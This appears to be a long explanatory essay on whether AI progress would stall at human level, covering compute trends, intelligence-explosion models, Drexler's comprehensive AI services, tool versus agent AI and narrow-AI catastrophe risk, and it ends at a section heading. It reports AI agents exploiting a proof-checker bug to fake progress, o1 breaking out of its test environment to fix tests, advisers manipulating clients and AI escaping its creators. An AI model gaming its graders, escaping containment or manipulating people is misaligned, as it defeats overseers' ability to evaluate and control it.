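Chalmers had no good figures to put into his argument. Genewein and colleagues begin with the supply of computing power, where the trends of the past decade have been fairly steady. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies invest about 2.5 times as much in hardware, and better algorithms make each unit of computing go about three times as far. The product is the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms:

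$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Rounded down, the yearly growth factor is ten. Over ten years, this compounds to a factor of $10^{10}$, or ten billion. For every copy of an AI system that developers can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

The weakest part of this projection is the growth in spending. Over ten years, better hardware contributes a factor of about 58, better algorithms about 59,000 and higher spending about 9,500. If companies spent just $100 billion on AI hardware this year, growth at that rate would take spending past $900 trillion a year in ten years. That is several times what the whole world economy now produces, so the growth must slow long before then. Genewein and colleagues therefore also calculate progress without any growth in spending. Better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a given AI workload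 at least fourfold a year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

None of this settles how capable the systems will be. Ten billion copies of a system that can't learn from experience still can't learn from experience. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, ten billion times as much computing gives ten more steps. If ability grows in proportion to computing, it also increases by a factor of ten billion. Genewein and colleagues think either could be true, or anything in between.

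The arithmetic does tell us that human-level AI would not stay scarce for long. It would also differ from a human worker in ways that grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds:

- They can take in and produce information faster.
- They can think faster.
- They can hold far more in memory.
- They can move to better hardware.
- Developers can copy them exactly, with everything they have learned, and pause or restart the copies at will.
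- The copies can share what they learn directly, without having to put it into words.

A typical person who gained the ability to read several books in seconds and make a thousand copies of themselves in a morning would no longer be typical. Similarly, a machine that only matched people on each task could still get far more done than they do, because it could work faster and be copied.

### Four ways past human level

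Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. The most familiar is scaling, or training larger models on more data with more computing power. Performance has improved along predictable curves, called scaling laws, but it is unclear when a better score amounts to a new ability. Computing power alone isn't enough even in chess, where searching every possible line of play is infeasible and good engines rely on methods for choosing which moves to ignore.

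Another route is a change of paradigm, such as a completely new design for AI systems or a new way to train them. Nobody can forecast this well. Genewein and colleagues write that even reaching human level will require some additions to current methods, and they report fairly broad agreement among researchers on this. One missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. Today's systems are so uneven in their abilities that fixing weaknesses like this one could take them straight past human level.

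AI systems could also become superintelligent as a group. If individual systems stalled at human level while computing power kept growing, developers could run millions of copies and organise them into companies, markets or research institutes. Large human organisations need layers of managers because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues therefore think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence once we count groups as well as individuals. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, has argued that a large population of human-level copies would be dangerous even without anything smarter.

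Large groups aren't always clever, though. In the experiments on ants and people, groups of people who could talk did only about as well as their average member. Human organisations gain a lot from specialists who know different things, while AI groups today gain mostly from working in parallel. It is still unclear how much a thousand copies of one model can add to each other's thinking.

The last route is recursive improvement, an idea from Good. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three forms of it. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors, which is like genetic evolution. They can produce proofs, tools and training data that later systems learn from, which is like culture. They can also divide up work and use the resources this saves to specialise further. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who couldn't have worked out general relativity if he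 had needed to farm for a living, no matter what books he owned.

### What might hold AI back

The same paper lists seven frictions that could slow or block these routes, along with possible ways around each one.

| Friction | How it could hold AI back | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run out of good new data | Simulations, practice, and data that AI systems generate |
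| Cost and resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, and greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | The current kind of system can't get to human level | New methods, which weaker AI could help to find |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | AI researchers, which developers can multiply quickly |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems that learned from human ideas can't form new ones | Large groups of systems, or learning directly from the world |
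| Evaluation problem | Nobody can grade superhuman work well enough or fast enough | Tests that AI systems write, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead governments to limit AI | Economic and military competition |

Most of these obstacles have no particular connection with human level. Chips and energy could run short at any level of AI ability, so it would be a coincidence if they ran short just as AI matched people. The data wall, the abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem are the best reasons to think that progress might slow near human level, because they come from AI's dependence on people to produce its data and grade its results.

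Models learn mainly from human writing, and good new text may run out within the decade. Training a model naively on its own output can make it worse. But a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself became far better than any person, and the same approach works wherever a computer can quickly check an answer, as in mathematics and programming. In biology, checking an answer may take months of laboratory work. A shortage of text might therefore hold AI near human level in some subjects and not in others.

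The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors. In a thought experiment, a current model learns from as much text as today's models do, but the text contains only the science of the centuries before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and the calculus. The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this, because they are answers, sometimes astonishing ones, to questions that people had already asked in terms they had already defined. Still, the barrier would limit only the kind of thinking AI can do. A system using only human concepts could still be much faster and more thorough than any human expert.

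The evaluation problem arises because training needs a way to tell better work from worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. If developers can't tell real progress from this sort of cheating, training may stop making systems more capable. It would be bad for AI to stall for this reason, because training might instead make systems better at fooling their graders.

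### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He mainly objects to the claim that it will then become orders of magnitude more intelligent in a short time. If his objections succeed, they support a long delay between human-level AI and superintelligence more than a permanent stop at human level.

Thorstad argues that research gets harder over time, like fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up its pace only by putting in vastly more money and people. Thorstad also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue.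 A 1960 model of population growth implied that the population would become infinite by 2026.

Ideas get harder to find as the easier ones are used up, but this slows progress only if the number of researchers doesn't grow fast enough to compensate, and AI could increase that number. Suppose AI systems doing AI research find a way to make AI twice as efficient, so that the same hardware runs twice as many of them. If the next doubling in efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the first, they finish it in three-quarters of the time and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much work, they need one and a half times as long and progress slows down.

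Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the standard model of this race, which economists first developed for ordinary technology. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI systems and $L$ the amount of research labour:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which efficiency improves and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, and it is lower the more that researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, the labour is the computing power $C$ times the efficiency $A$. Substituting $CA$ for $L$ and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

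$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

With a fixed amount of computing, growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and fades if it is smaller.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) express the same balance as a single number, the returns to research effort. Growth accelerates when this number is above 1, and they cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those returns lasted and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates rest on limited data, and Chan and colleagues describe the uncertainty as substantial. But unlike the figures for drugs, they are direct attempts to measure the quantity in dispute.

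Running more copies of a system doesn't make the system more intelligent. Ord points out that models of this kind describe an efficiency explosion but not an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to combine the two. In its model, greater capability raises the limit on what automated research can achieve, while greater efficiency provides more automated researchers to approach that limit. Growth eventually slows if either capability or efficiency lags too far behind. In particular, if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, people become the limiting factor.

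Thorstad makes a similar point about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go as fast as you like and the remaining tenth can't go any faster, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow part might be experiments that need a lot of computing, or training runs, which can take three months or more. Ord shows that, however large the improvements are, growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. This rules out the most dramatic growth curves, but it gives less reason to expect AI to stop at human level, because research that went ten times as fast would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

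Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the unit, as it did with the line from mouse to Einstein. Each 400-point gain in Elo chess rating makes a player's ratio of points won to points lost against the same opponent ten times higher, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio.

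The transition could also be slower for more ordinary reasons. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era essay, leaves open whether superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. Much of the work is routine, and even a genius has to wait for hardware. Pushing AI much past the ability of a talented person may also become steeply more expensive. The essay predicts a messy period of years, if not decades, in which AI is somewhat better than people but not utterly beyond them. AISafety.info expects even the more gradual scenarios under discussion to take years rather than centuries, and notes that chess and Go programs needed only years to go from matching the best players to far surpassing them.

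### The evidence of 2026

Companies have already handed over a good deal of their research to AI. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with at most broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. They judge that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

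About 10,000 OpenAI agents working as a group took 88 hours to prove that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, Live Science reported in September 2026 in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or a century of uninterrupted effort, in less than four days. The proof is good evidence that developers can use a very large group of agents to solve a problem that individual experts had failed to solve. It is weaker evidence that a group of human-level systems could do this, because each agent was presumably already excellent at mathematics. A computer could also check the proof, so the problem of evaluating the agents' work hardly arose. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents didn't find the method by themselves.

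There is also new evidence on whether current training methods are reaching their limits. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. That month the evaluation organisation METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed. The record covers less than a year of faster progress at one company, and predicting code better isn't the same as being able to do more. We also can't tell from it how much of the speed-up came from AI doing research. But it counts against the expectation that this kind of training would level off as models approached human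 ability.

Forecasters disagree widely. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

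These forecasts are mostly about when AI will catch up with people, and less about what happens next. Patel's dates leave perhaps two years between AI that matches the best AI researcher and AI that matches the best expert in every field, and even the latter would fall short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it. Someone who agreed with Erdil about 2040 could still expect a short gap after that. Yampolskiy equates AGI with superintelligence, so he would see no gap to forecast.

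### Human level as a stop on the way

Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a lack of motivation. People might decide against it, or the first AI systems smarter than humans might. AI companies have so far planned to go beyond human level, even when their plans included human-level AI as a stage.

OpenAI published the clearest such plan in July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and OpenAI said it had no way of doing this for a superintelligence. It proposed to first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and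 its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the project.

The plan depends on a gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. If one turned into the other within days, the automated researchers would have no time to finish their work. The plan also depends on OpenAI using the gap for alignment, although a system that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research as well. This second condition looks fragile given what happened. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Companies still want an automated researcher, but according to Chan and colleagues, the leading ones now aim to automate AI research and development in general.

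A month after leaving, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company with the opposite plan. It would go to superintelligence in a "straight shot" and sell nothing before that, so that no earlier product could distract it from safety or put it under commercial pressure. This plan gives up whatever the world might learn from living with human-level systems first, a drawback Sutskever seems to have come to take seriously. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. Both plans still end in superintelligence and differ only on whether to stop along the way.

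To stop AI development at human level, every developer with a human-level system would have to keep it from doing AI research, month after month, while its rivals could gain a great deal by cheating. Such a system is an AI researcher that its developer can copy much faster than people can be trained. Sustaining progress in computer chips takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and training that many people took decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a developer could run about twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computing power away from other jobs.

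Governments could try to stop AI development at human level. Ord mentions limits on how much capability may increase each month, compulsory pauses at set levels and bans on some kinds of recursive improvement. There are also proposals to ban superintelligence outright. Chalmers once discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether the American government might try to prevent human-level or greater AI because an intelligence explosion could be dangerous. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build such AI first.

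## Can AI be superhuman without being general?

The chess program Stockfish is superhuman at chess but can do nothing else, so an AI can be superhuman in one domain without being general. A large collection of limited systems might also provide everything people want from a superintelligence, such as new medicines and better AI, but this is less clear. If it could, people would lose much less by giving up both human-level AI and superintelligence.

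### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case that AI could be superhuman without being general. He calls his model "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. The services are comprehensive if together they cover practically everything people can do, and more.

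Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being good at something. The two nearly always go together in humans, but if a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, the engineer could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a system and then releasing a copy that doesn't change as it works. They can also pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, train a better version in one place and send it to every car. A released system can therefore be superhuman at its job without being able to learn a new one, and it is easier to test because it doesn't change.

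The next step is to give each system a bounded task. Drexler's main example is translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the translated text. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and psychology, because people write about those things, but Drexler argues that it would have no use for this knowledge except in translating. Better training would strengthen this limit, he argues, because any computing used for something else makes the system slower or its translations worse.

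Whether an AI service is bounded depends on what its training rewards. Drexler points out that an AI adviser trained to bring about good results has an incentive to manipulate its client's decisions. He would instead train it to predict the costs, benefits and risks of each option and leave the choice to the client. So a service is bounded only if its developers choose the right task, and they may not always notice when they have chosen the wrong one.

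Drexler then applies the same idea to AI research, which also consists of many tasks, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. None of them requires universal competence. If AI can speed up human tasks in general, it can speed up these, and the resulting tools will help to make better tools. Drexler accepts that this could lead to an intelligence explosion, but the improvement would happen across a large collection of specialised tools, with no single system rewriting itself. These tools could build a self-improving agent, but progress wouldn't depend on one.

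The last step explains where generality comes from. For Drexler, general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and developing an ability can be a service too. He pictures a space of all possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile that covers the tasks it can do. To find the right tile for a request, a program could turn the request into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and compare it with the vectors that represent the services. One common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

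$$\cos\theta = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert k \rVert}$$

$q$ stands for the request and $k$ for a service. The value is 1 if the vectors point the same way, and it is usually close to 0 for two random vectors with many dimensions. The shopping company Alibaba was already using a similar search to match customers with products, on a scale of billions.

If no existing service can handle a request, a layer of slower services trains a new system for the job. Below that, a still slower layer carries out AI research. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, although no single service could. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in his model means essentially the same as "general" in AGI.

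### The risks Drexler concedes

Drexler accepts that a world of AI services could be dangerous. Services that can build any kind of AI can build dangerous general agents, and he thinks somebody probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people would have superhuman advice and security services to protect them. But criminals could use advanced services too, and companies could use them to make addictive products that people enjoy despite being harmed by them. Automated research might also bring familiar problems, such as economic disruption, sooner than people expect.

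Connections between services create another risk. Drexler sees no clear boundary between agents and other systems, and he warns that a group of services might start to behave like an agent even though nobody designed it to. He thinks it is especially hard to deal with people who deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

These concessions limit what we can conclude from the model. It describes a way to have superhuman AI without a general agent, but that AI would also make such an agent easier to build. In a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler writes of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

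### Tools and agents

Drexler expects little practical demand for general agents, because people value AI for what it does and services could do all of it. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete "tool AIs" anyway. He takes the concept of a tool AI from Holden Karnofsky. A tool AI works out which action would best serve some purpose and reports it, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent also takes the action.

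Branwen's first argument is economic. People are a bottleneck of the kind that Thorstad describes in AI research. If a trading firm's staff cause half the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the firm's speed. A rival that removes its staff has no such limit. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

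Drexler accepts part of this. He expects people to hand fast decisions to AI, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, but not strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest several excellent options, and people can choose among them quickly.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. If somebody else picks the doses at random, the program needs on the order of 1,000 test results. If it picks the doses itself, so that each test halves the remaining range, it needs about ten, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. In simple problems like this one, the number of results needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ falls from roughly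 $1/\varepsilon$ to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Acting helped AlphaGo in a similar way, since playing against itself raised it from professional to superhuman level.

He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act.

The economic argument is the stronger of the two. In the argument about intelligence, Branwen counts almost any choice a program makes as an action, including which part of an image to examine and how long to keep computing. Drexler's services could make such choices without goals outside their tasks. Neither argument is about generality. The program that picks its own doses and a trading program are both agents in Branwen's sense, but both are narrow. Even if he is right that agents will replace tools, superhuman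 AI could still consist entirely of narrow systems.

An argument in *Tools want to become agents* comes closer to linking agency with generality. If somebody asks a powerful tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the answer may be to let the tool act, because it is one of those resources and perhaps the most useful one. This seems right for a tool that can plan for almost any goal, but it doesn't apply to a program that predicts toxicity, because such a program doesn't produce plans.

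### What companies had built by 2026

Drexler's forecast about specialisation has done badly. He thought it would be surprising if one network design turned out to be best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating French. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Companies have since trained large models on text about nearly everything, and a single model can translate, write programs and discuss medicine. General-purpose models did much of the most impressive specialised work of 2026, such as rewriting a program of 500,000 lines in another language. Separate systems for these jobs would each have had to learn many of the same things about language and reasoning, so training one model was often cheaper.

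He did better on AI research. AI now does a substantial share of it at the leading companies, and no single system rewrites itself. Current models are still weak at continual learning, according to Genewein and colleagues, so learning and competence also remain largely separate.

One could argue that general-purpose models are collections of specialists, though these specialists aren't services in Drexler's sense. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small "expert" networks and a component that selected a few of them for each piece of text. The experts specialised without anyone assigning them roles. Many large models now use a similar design. Developers train these experts together and can't easily test one alone or control what information it receives. Many of the safety benefits Drexler expected come from being able to do both.

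Branwen was right that companies would build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says they do so because users want agents, and expects training for effectiveness to make AI more agent-like anyway. It cites OpenAI's o1 as an example, which broke out of its test environment to fix tests that weren't working. The AI of 2026 fits parts of both forecasts. Developers mostly freeze it before release, as Drexler expected, but it is broad, and companies run it as an agent.

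### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Some researchers still think the field should aim for specialists. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) propose replacing AGI as the goal of AI research with a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure such a system by how quickly it learns new skills.

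They want a goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they think most definitions of AGI fail at least one of these tests. Legg and Hutter's measure requires doing well in every computable environment, which isn't feasible with finite resources. They consider definitions based on human ability inconsistent because they don't regard people as general. OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, is hard to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

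Their case for specialisation rests partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. They also argue that a system dividing a fixed amount of energy equally among $n$ tasks has only $1/n$ of it for each, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. They conclude that an AI for folding proteins should be separate from one for folding laundry.

The argument works against a system meant to do everything. It is much weaker against one that beats people at everything they care about, because those tasks are far fewer and many have a lot in common. Dividing the energy by $n$ assumes that nothing a system learns for one task helps with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but point out that unrelated ones can interfere. They also say that a generalist won't match a specialist at protein folding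 "unless it internally recovers specialization". This exception makes the prediction hard to test, since any successful generalist could be said to have specialised internally.

A system that can learn any important skill isn't narrow in any useful sense. If generality includes the range of tasks a system can learn, such a system would be more general than any person. It is close to Yampolskiy's idea of AGI, an agent that can efficiently learn anything that any other agent can. AlphaFold, which Goldfeder and colleagues praise as the archetype of specialisation, can't retrain itself for a new job, so it would do very badly on their measure. The adaptable intelligence would be whatever produces systems like AlphaFold, which Drexler already includes in his account as the service of developing new services.

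Developers could keep the adaptable system in a laboratory and release only specialized versions that can no longer learn. The laboratory would then still have a general system, even though the public had only narrow AI. If that system took a day to become better than people at a new job, a thousand copies could learn a thousand jobs in the same day. Together they would come close to a superintelligence, possibly within days.

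Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but they don't define the word. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument. It would matter a lot for safety, because useful tasks can include harmful ones, such as designing a virus, which somebody might find very useful.

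### Superintelligence for medicine

Microsoft has adopted something like specialised superintelligence as a company goal. In November 2025 it set up a team under its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, to work on what it calls humanist superintelligence. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", and it rejects unlimited systems with a high degree of autonomy. Fortune (2025) quoted Suleyman as rejecting "narratives about a race to AGI". In an essay that Business & Finance republished, he calls the approach a safer path and gives the example of accurate, affordable medical diagnosis. Medicine was still a goal in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, dated October 2026.

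The goal leaves much room for general systems. Suleyman's other examples include clean energy, which is a specific domain, but also AI companions that would ease the mental load of daily life and transform education. Such a companion would have to be about as general as any AI product on sale. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Microsoft also planned to build frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world, and described the launch as a sign that the company wanted to catch up in the race to AGI.

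Even medicine is broad. To make a diagnosis, a system has to understand a patient's account of an illness, interpret images and test results, and recognise when somebody has left something out. The easiest way to build such a system may be to train a general-purpose model and then adapt it, in which case the model underneath the medical product would still be general.

### Splitting up a drug-discovery project

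Biomedical research is a good test of Drexler's model because people who worry about general agents often use it as an example. They imagine that someone tells a superintelligence to cure cancer, and it steals resources and kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody is likely to build one generic system to learn all of biomedical research as a single task. The work involves many jobs that need different skills, and the law already requires people to oversee some of them.

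A project to find one new drug might use these services:

| Service | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | a disease | proteins that may cause it |
| Structure prediction | a protein's amino acid sequence | the protein's shape |
| Molecule design | the shape | molecules that might bind to the protein |
| Toxicity prediction | a molecule | the chance that it is harmful |
| Synthesis | a molecule that looks safe | a sample, which robots make |
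| Laboratory testing | the sample | its effect on diseased cells |

Each of these is a bounded task, and a system could be superhuman at any one of them without being able to do the others. A simple program can pass the results from one service to the next, as long as everything goes well.

Suppose a molecule works in cells but fails in mice. The liver may be breaking it down, the dose may be too low, the protein may matter less in mice than in people, or the test on cells may have been misleading. Which service the project should return to depends on the explanation. Somebody has to understand the project as a whole to choose between the explanations, design an experiment that wasn't in the original plan and judge whether the drug is still worth pursuing. No service in the table does any of this, so the project needs general planning. It also needed planning at the start, to choose the disease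 and decide how much risk to patients would be acceptable.

Drexler would leave the major decisions to people, with AI systems managing the project and explaining the likely consequences of each proposal. Keeping people in charge would slow the project very little at first, but proportionally more as the narrow services improved. If a full cycle of design and testing takes 28 days and people spend two of those days deciding what to do next, removing people from the process would make the project only about 8% faster. If better robots and simulations cut the other 26 days to two, human decisions would take up half the cycle, and removing people would double the speed.

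An AI that took over the planning would need a broad knowledge of biology, some statistics and a sense of what things cost, but it wouldn't have to write poetry or run a company. It could in principle be much less general than a person. A company would probably still use a general-purpose model, because such models already exist and a specialized planner would have to be built from scratch.

### General intelligence from lesser agents

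The planning might also come from a group of systems, none of them general. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this possibility "patchwork AGI". In their example, no single agent can produce a financial report. A coordinating agent has one agent search for news and company filings, another extract the figures and a third write code to analyse the trends, and then it combines the results.

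They expect economics to push AI in this direction. The best model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, which creates demand for specialized models. Shared communication standards make it easy for one company's agent to find and use another's. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone added a better coordinating program to a network that already had the necessary skills. Agents might also manage without a coordinator by buying skills from one another. People could fill the remaining gaps, for example by doing laboratory work while the agents decided its purpose.

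Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a forerunner and describe a structure much like his. Drexler finds it reassuring because developers can specify and inspect each part, while Tomašev and colleagues worry about networks that nobody designed as a whole. They differ mostly because they have different circumstances in mind. A drug company that assembles its own services can know what each one does, but nobody has that kind of overview of an open market in which millions of agents hire each other.

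Patchwork AGI is still a hypothesis, and the financial example gives it only modest support. The coordinator in that example has to break a request into parts and judge the results, and an agent that could do this for almost any request would itself be fairly general. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem aren't a good test of the hypothesis, because each was presumably very capable already.

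People might not notice if a patchwork AGI emerged, because developers usually test one system at a time, and each agent in the network would correctly test as less than general. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can routinely complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Without such monitoring, every developer could obey a ban on general systems while their connected products formed a general system.

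## Can a narrow system cause a catastrophe?

People worry about superintelligence because it would have the abilities needed to overpower humanity. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala considers a system with only those abilities. It might be worse than people at most things, so it wouldn't count as a superintelligence, but it could do the same damage. Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and discusses three: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He expects there are others, including some nobody knows about yet.

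Sotala is right that a system doesn't have to be good at everything to be dangerous. But he is describing a "dumb" AGI, a general system that is weak in many areas, and it doesn't follow that a narrow system could do as much harm. Cyberwarfare, for example, requires an attacker to choose a target, find a way in, notice when the defenders respond and change the plan. A program that can do only one of these jobs needs people to do the rest, so its danger depends largely on what they contribute.

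### How much ability is enough

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Sotala considers this too high a bar, because an AI could kill most of humanity and destroy itself in the process without ever dominating the world. He adds a "major strategic advantage", a lead large enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe, which he defines as ten million or more deaths.

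A narrow system could much more plausibly provide a major advantage than a decisive one. An AI could cause ten million deaths without having to manage what happens after the attack, but to dominate the world it would have to hold on to power afterwards, dealing with resistance, breakdowns and unplanned events.

The level of ability that counts as dangerous also depends on the world's defences. Sotala's example is biological warfare, where an attacker's skill matters only relative to the skill of the people trying to stop an outbreak. The same program could be a serious threat in a country that needs a year to produce a vaccine and a much smaller one in a country that needs a month, so testing the program alone would not show how dangerous it is. A person of ordinary intelligence with the authority to launch a nuclear arsenal could start a world war, because their power comes from the weapons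 and the office. A very simple machine in the same position could be just as dangerous.

### Risks by level of AI

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts several dozen possible disasters by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes them. It counts only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, which is a stricter definition than Sotala's. The table below gives some of its examples, leaving out disasters for which people and AI share responsibility and those that result from many parties interacting or from no agent at all.

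| Level of AI | People bring it about | The AI brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI that already existed when they wrote | An accident in critical infrastructure; terrorists using AI for dangerous biotechnology; owners who use AI to dominate the world | No example |
| Narrow AI that they expected soon, such as robots with some language | A wrong command to a robot army; swarms of killer drones; hasty use of untested systems | Ransomware that improves itself |
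| "Young" AI, from about human level to somewhat above | No example | An AI kills people to dominate the world, or stages a disaster to escape its creators |
| "Mature" AI, which has taken over the Earth | No example | An AI pursues an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, at humanity's expense |

As AI becomes more powerful, responsibility moves from people to the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger describe narrow systems as "primarily dependent on humans" and conclude that methods for controlling a superintelligence probably wouldn't work on them. They think a narrow system could give its owners a decisive advantage, for instance by helping the secret service of a nuclear superpower, which already has an army and a great deal of money and information. But in that case the superpower would dominate the world, with AI as one of its tools.

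A classification like this shows what could happen, but Turchin and Denkenberger leave the probabilities to later work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophe, and this is a bigger gap than the missing probabilities.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (where a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend) and systemic risks, which arise when AI becomes part of larger social and technical systems. These categories suggest three ways a narrow system could lead to catastrophe. A person could misuse it, it could fail while running something critical, or it could cause harm by its own actions. People supply general intelligence in all three cases, but at different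 stages.

### A person misuses the tool

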